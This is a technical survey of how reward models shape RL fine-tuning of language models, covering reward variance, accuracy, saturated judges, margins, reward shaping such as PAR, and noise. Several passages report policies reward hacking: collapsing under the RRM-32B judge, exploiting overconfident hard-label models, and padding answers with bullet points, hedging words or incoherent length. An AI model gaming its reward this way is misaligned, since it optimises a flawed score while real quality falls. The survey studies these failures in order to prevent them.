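| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and ground-truth gain | Variance with accuracy, and ground-truth gain |
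|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as ground truth | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, another normalisation | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |

In the last setting, the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances (0.685 to 0.755), so variance could explain little of the difference in their results. Across the other settings, variance predicts well how fast the policy raises the score it trains on. Predicting real improvement also requires knowing the reward model's accuracy.

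In the run with another normalisation, the researchers divided each model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance, so every model began training with the same average spread. The variance from the original normalisation still had a correlation of 0.936 with the proxy gain, so the average size of the score differences cannot fully explain why variance matters. It may also matter how the spread is distributed over prompts, or how easily the policy can learn what a reward model favours.

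The compressed model is also limited evidence, because it shows only that training slows down when half of the prompts carry almost no signal, as expected. Accurate reward models may not tend to have this defect in practice. ArmoRM's own low variance is a more natural example, but ArmoRM supplied both the training labels and the final measure of quality, and human judges might have spread their scores differently.

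### Public reward models

A second set of experiments used reward models that developers can download. Razin and colleagues chose four with very different RewardBench scores and used each to train six policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families, with ArmoRM again as the ground truth. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 after supervised fine-tuning, the results were:

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Proxy gain | Ground-truth gain |
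|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.562 | 0.737 | 0.484 | 0.278 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.500 | 0.716 | 0.487 | 0.280 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.600 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.320 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.898 | 0.274 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and the largest proxy gain for all six policies. But it never gave the largest ground-truth gain, and for four policies it gave the smallest. It was the least accurate of the four reward models on each policy's own answers. A large spread thus makes the policy quickly learn to give answers the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Part of the spread may not reflect quality at all, because an oversensitive reward model gives different scores to equally good answers.

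RewardBench was a better guide to ground-truth gains here than the theorems might suggest. Its leader, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, gave the largest ground-truth gain for four of the six policies, although some of the gaps were no larger than the variation between runs. When the researchers replaced RLOO with GRPO on three policies, RM-Gemma-2B again had the largest proxy gain but never the largest ground-truth gain. For Pythia-1B under GRPO, GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave clearly the largest ground-truth gain, though it had the lowest variance of the four reward models. The reward model with the most spread did not give the largest ground-truth gain in any of these cases.

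Part of the same research group ran a larger comparison in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), training four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between accuracy and ground-truth gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for a harm-aware version of accuracy that discounts errors unlikely to mislead the policy. Accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark predicted the results less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

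Their results show that the best reward model for one policy can be the worst for another. Of the 13 reward models, the small internlm2-1_8b-reward raised the ground-truth reward of OLMo-2-1B-SFT the most, by 0.281. When it was used to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the ground-truth reward fell by 1.945, while each of the other 12 reward models raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. Its accuracy on the UltraFeedback pairs was 0.828 in both cases, because those pairs do not depend on the policy. A fall of this size looks more like reward hacking than slow learning, so checking the spread alone might not have caught it.

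Shang and colleagues also prove that a policy can learn more slowly when the initial variance is higher. In their example, the policy seldom writes the best answer but often writes a mediocre one that scores almost as well. Giving the mediocre answer a low score reduces the initial variance, yet the policy reaches the best answer sooner. With the original scores, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer and the variance collapses during training, which cannot be seen by measuring the variance beforehand.

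### Whether rescaling cures low variance

Multiplying all scores by a constant greater than 1 raises their variance without changing the reward model's accuracy. Whether this helps depends on how the model has compressed its scores.

If a reward model has shrunk all its scores by the same factor, even by 1,000, multiplying them by that factor fully restores their margins, their gradient and their weight relative to the KL penalty. The update is then as reliable as with uncompressed scores. The slow reward model in the proof above can be like this, with evenly spaced scores that only need multiplying by T. The normalisation in the Pythia experiment would also have reversed a uniform compression, and a version of ArmoRM with all its scores shrunk would have trained the language model exactly as well as the original.

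When a reward model compresses rewards more on some prompts than on others, a common multiplier, like Adam's rescaling, leaves the ratio between the prompts' gradients unchanged, so the compressed prompts still have little influence. The compressed ArmoRM has this defect, which is why normalisation did not fix it. Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore the balance, but with side effects that a later section covers.

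Even a separate multiplier for each prompt can't correct the scores when some differences between answers to the same prompt are compressed more than others. If a bad, a good and an excellent answer score 0, 0.98 and 1, the gap between good and excellent is 2% of the range, and multiplying the scores leaves it at 2%. Only a transformation that stretches the top of the range more than the bottom can increase that share. Saturated judges, which the next section covers, produce scores like these.

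In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards did not change the pattern of results. Because multiplication also amplifies noise, they suggest combining it with more answers per prompt, or training the reward model to produce larger margins.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Many newer reward models are judges: language models that write out their reasoning before naming the better of two answers. Their benchmark accuracy can be just as uninformative. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

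| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

Each judge then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability. The average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

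Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the judges' reasoning. They had another model, Gemini-3-Pro, compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. One such reason was preferring an answer for its bullet points when its real merit was empathy. A policy trained with such a judge can learn to add bullet points without showing more empathy.

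Across the judges in their study, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's final performance. A stricter score, which counts a verdict only if its reasons also match, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. That second range may be too high, because there were few judges and the researchers had trained some of them to match the reference reasoning. The comparison supports the claim that accuracy is not enough, but the researchers did not measure reward variance, so it does not show whether spread contributed to the collapse.

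A more accurate judge can also train a worse policy when margins play no role. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the policy writes two answers, a judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the other. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size than judges that answered at once, but they produced policies with lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier version of one judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

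Compressed margins cannot explain these reversals, because the judge's verdict has no magnitude. The more accurate judges may make more mistakes on the kinds of answers that a policy learns to write during training. The result itself is uncertain, because the ratings came from another trained judge in the same model family. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from policies trained with the quick judges in only 42.

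### A selection procedure

Both spread and on-policy accuracy are cheap to measure compared with a full training run, and the same sampled answers serve for both.

1. Sample and score answers as in the previous section, using several hundred training prompts, about ten answers to each and every candidate reward model.
2. Divide each model's scores by their overall standard deviation before computing the variance within each prompt. Look at the average and also at the share of prompts with almost no variance, because a reasonable average can hide a large group of prompts without signal.
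3. Have people, or a strong judge unrelated to the candidates, compare pairs of these same answers, and compute each candidate's accuracy. Small differences need many labels. Telling an accuracy of 0.66 from one of 0.64 takes about 4,500 pairs, or fewer if the two models tend to err on the same pairs.
4. Drop the candidates that do clearly worse than the others on either measure. RM-Gemma-2B would fail on accuracy, and the compressed ArmoRM would fail on spread.
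5. Run a short training trial with each remaining candidate and compare the resulting policies by a measure of quality that none of the candidates supplied. A rise in proxy reward does not count, since it rose under RRM-32B too.

Razin and colleagues averaged variance and accuracy into a convenient single number, but no theory supports weighting the two equally, and the variance depends on how rewards are normalised. Setting a minimum for each is safer. A developer who switches to another starting policy has to measure both again.

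## Whether a confident reward model flattens the gradient

A confident reward model can make the policy's gradient steeper. This is one of three different situations that people conflate when they worry that confidence leaves the policy with too little gradient.

### Three meanings of confidence

A Bradley–Terry reward model is confident when the margin between its scores for two answers is large. A preference probability P corresponds to a margin of log(P / (1 − P)), so raising P from 73% to 99.9% widens the margin from 1 to 6.9. For a policy that writes both answers equally often and trains on the raw scores, the gradient rises from 0.25 to 1.73. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this as a strength of Bradley–Terry training, because wide score gaps give reinforcement learning a steep reward to optimize.

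A bounded output can saturate, which has the opposite effect. If a judge reports the probability that an answer is acceptable, then as it becomes more confident that two answers are acceptable, both scores approach 1 and the gap between them shrinks, even if the judge could still rank one above the other.

A reward model may also be confident that every answer the current policy writes is good. This can flatten even unbounded scores, because answers that the model rates as equally good get nearly equal scores. That does little harm if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the scores don't help the policy distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. In machine translation, *GRRM* (2026) finds that language models grading one translation at a time often award the maximum mark, and proposes grading all the translations in a group together.

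When the scores tie exactly, no rescaling helps, and standard GRPO implementations set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect of adding artificial failures to a group of correct answers. With eight correct answers and one added failure, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.33. Because all eight get the same advantage, the update still does not favour one over another. The paper reports that larger advantages did not improve performance.

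### Scores of 6, 7 and 8

Suppose a policy writes three answers, A, B and C, equally often, and a reward model gives them raw scores of 6, 7 and 8. A developer who wants rewards between 0 and 1 passes the scores through a sigmoid.

| | A | B | C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.82 |
| Raw score minus mean | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0.82 |
| Sigmoid of score | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 | 0.0009 |
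| Sigmoid minus mean | −0.0012 | +0.0003 | +0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Raw score, group-normalised | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, group-normalised | −1.37 | +0.36 | +1.00 | 1 |

The sigmoid shrinks the spread of rewards by a factor of about 900. Under RLOO, the reward gradient shrinks by about as much, while a KL penalty with an unchanged coefficient stays the same size and dominates the update. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so its advantages keep their usual size. So whether saturation flattens the gradient depends on the algorithm as well as the reward model.

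Group normalisation does not restore the equal spacing of the raw scores, in which C is as far above B as B is above A. After the sigmoid, the gap between A and B is 2.7 times the gap between B and C, because near the upper limit each extra point of raw score closes about 63% of the remaining distance. B would have zero advantage under the raw scores, but now has a positive one. The policy therefore learns mainly to avoid A, and much less to prefer C to B.

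Noise can also become a problem if it enters after the sigmoid. Small errors in the raw score shrink along with the real differences, so the sigmoid makes them no more or less harmful. Errors that enter later do not shrink, and group normalisation then enlarges them about 1,100 times. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models such errors as independent Gaussian noise to find how often they give an answer an advantage of the wrong sign. If the noise has standard deviation s, subtracting the mean of G answers leaves an error with standard deviation s·√(1 − 1/G). For answer C, noise of 0.001 gives the wrong sign 13% of the time and noise of 0.01 gives it 46% of the time, though neither would matter on the raw scores.

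Rounding alone can make the rewards for B and C equal. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in model training, has no values between 0.9961 and 1, so software that stored these rewards in bfloat16 would round both to exactly 1.

Two recent methods try to reduce the judge's noise. *Judging the Judges* (2026) has two judges rate each answer and gives an advantage of zero to any answer on which they strongly disagree. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) has one judge rank all the correct answers to a prompt in a single pass. Over four repeated scorings of the same answers, the variance between repeats was 0.016 with this method, compared with 0.026 when the judge scored each answer separately. Lower is better here because this variance measures the judge's inconsistency with itself. Neither method restores differences between answers that the judge's scale has already removed.

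### An accurate judge with nearly constant scores

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of saturation during training. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria an answer meets, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The judges were built from Qwen3 models of several sizes. A generative judge writes a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. A probe judge adds to a frozen language model a small linear classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. GPT-4o supplied the classifiers' training labels.

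Each judge then provided the reward for a GRPO run. The runs trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science questions, with four answers per question, and differed only in the judge. After 800 steps, GPT-4o scored each policy on 100 held-out questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Score of trained policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
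| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B generative | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Macro-F1 is a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The 8B probe had the highest agreement and trained the worst policy. To find out why, Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of four answers from step 800 of three of the runs:

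| Judge | Mean reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B generative | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

The 8B probe gave every sampled answer a probability close to 1 on every criterion, while GPT-4o gave the same policy an average score of about 0.5. The probe's bounded output was at its upper limit, and it was wrong to rate every answer as good. One answer from this policy contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o scored it 0.

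The evidence that saturation caused the poor result is weaker. The diagnostic covers only 32 answers per judge, from one training seed at the end of the run, and each judge scored a different policy's answers. The 8B probe's scores may have been flat from the start, giving the policy little to learn from. Or they may have become flat only after the policy learned to produce answers that the probe scored highly. Measurements from the first few dozen steps would help distinguish these explanations.

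Saturation did not necessarily deprive the policy of gradient, because GRPO turns even a standard deviation of 0.0005 into advantages of ordinary size. Any harm from saturation probably came from noise and distorted spacing between scores. The generative judge's scores had the widest spread, varying three times as much as the 1.7B probe's, but the judge agreed with GPT-4o far less often than the probe did, and its policy finished second.

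The accuracy figures may also not apply to the probes in the training runs, which were fitted on only 500 labelled answers rather than 2,400. A larger model's internal state has more dimensions, which makes it easier for a linear classifier to separate a small set of labels perfectly. Further fitting then pushes the classifier's probabilities towards 0 and 1. This could explain why the 8B probe saturated, but the study did not test it.

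### How large margins arise

When a reward model scores the preferred answer in a pair above the other by a margin m, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to m has size σ(−m). This is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0009 at 7. The reward model therefore learns less from a pair as it pulls the two scores apart. The gradient that vanishes here is the one that trains the reward model. When the policy trains on raw scores, the same large margin gives it a strong push.

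The slope never quite reaches zero, so if every label is a clear win and the model can fit them all, more training keeps widening the margins. Labels that record disagreement prevent this. If three of four annotators prefer an answer, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1.

A margin loss replaces −log σ(m) with −log σ(m − M), where M is a margin chosen for the pair. With M = 2, a pair whose rewards already differ by 2 still has a slope of 0.5, compared with 0.12 under the ordinary loss. Researchers usually set M by asking annotators how much better the preferred answer is. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a reward model for role-playing dialogue, instead sets M by how much more predictable the preferred answer is than the rejected one under the reward model's own language-model head. This reward model ranked answers 13% better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry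 model. A policy trained on its preferences with DPO also did very well on role-play benchmarks, but the DPO loss uses only which answer won, so this does not test how wider margins affect a policy gradient.

The accuracy gain can be much smaller. In a separate role-play comparison in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a margin term raised pairwise accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, and from 73.8% to 75.3% when the training data included general conversations.

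Developers can also change the margins by choosing which answer pairs to train on. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) kept the pairs whose two answers had a large and consistent difference in reward. On three open models, this improved both the reward models' calibrated accuracy and the policies that RLHF produced. Larger margins may have helped, but pairs with a clear winner also have fewer wrong labels, which alone could explain the gain.

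Best-of-N preference data stretches margins more systematically. Someone samples N answers to a prompt, marks the best as preferred, and pairs it with either a random one of the others or the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the reward that a Bradley–Terry model learns from such data. They assume that the rejected answer is an independent draw, which ordinary best-of-N data approximates as N grows. The margin between two answers then increases roughly in proportion to N, at a rate that depends on where the two answers rank among everything the sampling model writes. Their formulas give these increases for each additional candidate:

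| Percentile ranks of the two answers | Best against random | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| 10th and 50th | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| 50th and 90th | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 90th and 99th | 0.10 | 2.40 |

When rejected answers are picked at random, the reward model learns to score bad and average answers much further apart than good and excellent ones. A policy that already writes good answers would then get small score differences where they matter most, even though the reward has no upper limit. Using the worst answer as the rejected one spreads out the scores at the top of the range.

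A drawback of a larger N is that the data contain fewer comparisons between middling answers. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, a reward model trained with N = 2 was up to 10% more accurate than one trained with N = 8, though larger values of N gave higher accuracy when pairs were scarce. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Pukdee and colleagues do not determine the effect on a trained policy.

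### Hard labels, soft labels and anchors

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined how differences in margins affect the policy. They trained two Bradley–Terry models on preference data in which several annotators had judged each pair. One model used soft labels, the share of annotators preferring each answer, and the other used hard labels, which record only the majority's choice. The hard-label model had larger margins.

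The hard-label model was also overconfident. When both models were trained on the MultiPref dataset, it had a Brier score of 0.295 on a benchmark of human preferences, while the soft-label model had a score of 0.236. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so a model that always answered 50% would get 0.25.

The researchers also trained Gaussian reward models, which give each answer a mean score and a standard deviation. Preference data alone cannot determine the scale of these scores, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same constant leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The proposed solution is to add two anchor labels per answer, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer exceeds the low one with probability 97.7% and the high one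 with probability 50%, then its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation must be 1.

Each reward model was then used to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with PPO on 20,000 samples. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, served as the measure of true quality. The soft-label, hard-label and plain Gaussian models had performed about equally well in best-of-N selection. Under PPO, however, the policies trained on the hard-label and plain Gaussian models soon deteriorated through reward hacking, while those trained on the anchored models stayed stable and performed well.

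In the hard-label result, the policy with the more confident Bradley–Terry reward model had enough gradient to move, and it moved towards the reward model's mistakes. This is the opposite of what we would expect if confidence flattened the gradient. Scale may explain part of this, because larger margins weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward unless the developer adjusts for it. The anchored models' success is harder to attribute to their handling of uncertainty, because their anchor labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 judges, which added information about quality.

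### Flattening the reward on purpose

If a policy does most of its reward hacking at very high scores, flattening the reward there could help. The flattening keeps the ranking of the answers and changes only the distances between their scores.

Two transformations are common, and both start by subtracting a reference score. Preference As Reward (PAR), from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, uses

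r′ = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the model before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, r′ is the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. The earlier log-sigmoid transformation, from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), uses log σ(r − r_ref). It treats the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good as the quantity to maximise, so improving a poor answer counts for more than improving one that is already good.

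The slope of each transformation shows how much of a small difference in raw score survives:

| Raw score minus reference | Slope of sigmoid | Slope of log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The sigmoid is steepest at the reference and flattens on both sides, so it also weakens the signal between bad and very bad answers. The log-sigmoid keeps almost the full slope below the reference and flattens only above it. But the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a few terrible answers can produce very large negative rewards.

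Fu and colleagues compared reward transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback. After one epoch, a DeepSeek-V3 judge compared each policy's answers with those of the supervised model it started from. The win rates are adjusted for length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
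| Score clipped to one standard deviation around running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Training on raw scores made the policy's answers long and often incoherent. Clipping did not help, probably because its limits follow the running mean and so rise with the scores. The min–max rescaling does not flatten the top of the range, but it came within four points of PAR. In a second epoch, however, its win rate fell while PAR's held up.

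Some of PAR's benefit may come from a smaller reward scale. The sigmoid's slope is never above 0.25, so it shrinks every margin at least fourfold and makes the KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to the reward. In the same setting, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores also improved the win rate. No run compared PAR with raw scores divided by four, which would separate the effect of scale from the sigmoid's other effects.

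Another part of the explanation is that PPO's value network has trouble predicting very large rewards, and its errors then spread into the advantages. A theorem in the paper bounds the variance of the returns by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards, but the experiments use a γ of 0.999, which makes this bound a million. A more informative bound is that the variance of a reward between 0 and 1 can never exceed 0.25.

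PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no value network and whose normalisation undoes any shrinkage common to a whole group. For Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO on conversations about helpfulness, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and ended near 0.62 with PAR. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). PAR also barely improved the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

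### Choosing the centre

Both transformations need a reference score because a Bradley–Terry model leaves the overall level of the scores for each prompt undefined. Scores of 6, 7 and 8 imply the same preferences as −1, 0 and 1, but the sigmoid maps the first set to nearly equal values just below 1 and spreads the second set much further apart. If the reference answer in the earlier example scores 7, subtracting that score before applying the sigmoid gives rewards of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. Their standard deviation is 0.19, about 200 times the value without centring. In the PPO experiments, an uncentred sigmoid did much worse than PAR, and one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

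The sigmoid is flat from the start if its centre is far below or far above the policy's scores. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid centred 3 points above the reference, which has a slope of only 0.0004 at the reference. The policy improved slowly at first and later began reward hacking. The log-sigmoid works better with a high centre because it stays steep below the centre. The version in their comparison was centred at the 85th percentile of the reference answers' scores, so most answers began on the steep side.

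The sigmoid's centre also determines where the policy stops gaining much from a higher score, and it is sensible to set that point according to where the reward model is reliable. In these experiments, the probability that PAR uses as its reward tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8 but predicted them poorly above that. A reward of 0.8 corresponds to a raw score 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope.

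Before a run, a developer can score a few hundred policy answers and reference answers to the same prompts, then check the differences in score. The sigmoid keeps at least 42% of its maximum slope for differences between −2 and 2. If most differences later rise above 2, subtracting the score of a stronger reference would restore the gradient, but it would also push the policy towards even higher scores, where the reward model may be unreliable. The developer should first collect new comparisons from people or an independent judge.

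## Pass/fail, partial credit or continuous scores

A developer who trains a model to write programs can reward only the programs that pass every test, give credit for each test passed, or ask a reward model for a continuous score. People often call the finer options smoother, but that word covers three separate properties:

- Granularity is the number of distinct values the reward can take. Pass/fail has two, credit for each of ten tests has eleven, and a reward model has practically no limit.
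- Local smoothness is how little the reward changes between similar answers. A pass/fail check gives 1 to a correct solution and 0 to the same solution with a slip in the last digit.
- Stability is how steadily the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly.

A reward can have one of these properties without the others. For example, many reward models give continuous scores but rate two equally good answers very differently.

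### Ties and the best policy

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when several answers tie for best, a tiny change in reward can abruptly change the optimal policy. Suppose answers A and B both earn a reward of 1. Any mixture of the two is then optimal, but adding 0.01 to either answer's reward makes always writing that answer the only optimal policy. If one answer leads by a clear margin, a change this small doesn't affect the optimal policy.

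Pass/fail rewards create many ties, because every correct answer earns the same score, however long or badly reasoned it is. Xu uses these ties to explain why a small length penalty or format bonus can change a model's style abruptly.

The proposed remedy is entropy regularisation, the entropy bonus described earlier, with a weight of α. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/α), so the probabilities change smoothly with the reward. With α = 0.1, adding 0.01 to B's reward raises B's probability from 50% to only 52.5%. However, the policy also keeps writing worse answers. At the same α, if two answers had rewards of 1 and 0.9, it would choose the worse one 27% of the time. A KL penalty has a similar smoothing effect.

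These results describe the best possible policy, which a training run may take a very long time to reach. In the two-answer policy from earlier sections, raising the probability of the better answer from 50% to 90% takes 13 units of training time with a margin of 1, and about 1,300 with a margin of 0.01. GRPO's normalisation largely removes this delay when there are no other reward differences in the group. Because a finer score breaks ties, the developer has to know which differences between answers it rewards.

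### What finer scores add

The main benefit of partial credit is that fewer groups have the same reward for every answer. Suppose a task has two constraints, and the policy meets the easier one 40% of the time and the harder one 5% of the time, independently. It then meets both 2% of the time. With an all-or-nothing reward, all the answers get the same reward in 85% of groups of eight. If meeting each constraint adds 0.5 to the reward, this happens in only about 1% of groups.

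However, most of the new signal concerns the easier constraint. Of the answers that earn exactly 0.5, 93% meet that constraint and miss the harder one.

### Adding random noise

Reward dithering breaks ties without measuring anything new. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, add a small random number to each discrete reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In the main experiments the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03. With Gaussian noise, test accuracy on three benchmarks was:

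| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| MATH | 39.0% | 48.0% | 52.6% |
| Geometry3K | 40.4% | 43.1% | 44.7% |

The runs with noise also did better after 1,000 steps than ordinary GRPO did after 9,000. Wei and colleagues suggest that the noise encourages exploration by giving varied rewards to partly correct answers. But the noise is independent of the answer, so a partly correct answer is no more likely to gain from it than a completely wrong one.

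The noise does not change the expected update of a plain policy gradient. It adds the average of ε · ∇ log π, where ε is the noise, and that average is zero because ε has mean zero and does not depend on the answer. Wei and colleagues prove this too, and show that the noise increases the variance of the gradient estimate.

They then mistakenly argue that the noise speeds up training. They add its variance to the reward variance in Razin and colleagues' minimum training time, but that minimum depends on how the reward varies from answer to answer when training uses exact gradients, and independent noise averages out of an exact gradient. Even a lower minimum would not guarantee faster training.

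GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even small noise has a large effect on a tied group. If four answers all fail and noise gives them rewards of 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.04, their advantages become 0.73, −0.37, 1.10 and −1.46. Noise ten times smaller would produce the same advantages. At the first update on a batch, the effects of this noise still average to zero. By contrast, in a group of eight with one success, noise of 0.03 shrinks the useful part of the advantages by only about 0.4%.

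The benefit, if it is real, must therefore come from side effects of random updates, such as extra exploration, rather than better information about the answers. Two of the paper's comparisons fit this reading. Adding noise to continuous scores from a reward model, which seldom tie, made no visible difference. Dithering also did better than a method that replaces tied groups with groups containing real differences, which would be surprising if the missing signal were the main problem. Earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models, but dithering also helped Llama and Mistral models.

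### Differences between equally good answers

A reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same answer, so its errors are not random noise. If it scores cautious wording slightly too high, the policy can learn to be cautious. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) therefore argues that the source of the variance in reward matters more than its amount. Variance helps when it separates better answers from worse ones, and harms when it separates answers that are equally good.

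They replace ranking accuracy with two measures. Both use a tolerance ε, below which a difference in score counts as a tie:

Discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b )

Specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good )

One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight candidate answers name someone who won a title that year. The reward model Skywork V1 gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, gets −18.8. With a tolerance of 3, the model's discriminative ability on these answers is 83.3%, but its specificity is only 25%. Training on these scores would teach the policy to prefer some champions to others, although any of them is a correct answer.

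A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still have low specificity. Suppose true quality has two levels, and the reward model adds an error that is always smaller than half the gap between them. It then scores every better answer above every worse one, but almost never gives two equally good answers the same score. If the errors are spread evenly over that range and the policy writes good and bad answers equally often, a quarter of the reward variance comes from the errors. Once the policy writes only good answers, all of the variance comes from the errors. A threshold halfway between the two levels would remove the errors and preserve every real difference in quality.

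In practice nobody knows where the thresholds lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them for each group of answers:

1. Run the reward model on each answer four times, switching off a random 2% of its units each time. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout, and the spread of the four scores estimates how uncertain the model is.
2. For each pair of answers, use these estimates to calculate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen tolerance Δ.
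3. Form clusters in which every pair has a probability above a second threshold.
4. Replace each answer's score with the rank of its cluster, counted in whole numbers.

For Skywork V1, the tolerance Δ is 10 and the probability threshold is 0.8. If two answers score 12 and 8, each with an uncertainty of 3, the probability that their scores differ by less than 10 is 92%, so they can share a cluster. With scores of 12 and 4 and the same uncertainties, the probability is 68%, which is too low. The procedure makes training about 15% slower. Taking more dropout samples did not improve the results, so the tolerance may matter more than the uncertainty estimate.

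On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, clustering raised specificity for all four reward models tested but somewhat reduced discriminative ability. GRM's specificity rose from 41% to 79%, while its discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. ArmoRM's specificity was only 35% before clustering. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM as the ground truth in their experiments, so some of the ground-truth gains they measured may reflect its preferences between equally good answers.

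To test whether a policy exploits such preferences, Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately trained a reward model to favour hedging. In most of its training pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other did not, but in 20% of pairs the answers were equally correct and the label favoured the one with more hedging words. A policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on clustered scores hedged much less and kept its accuracy.

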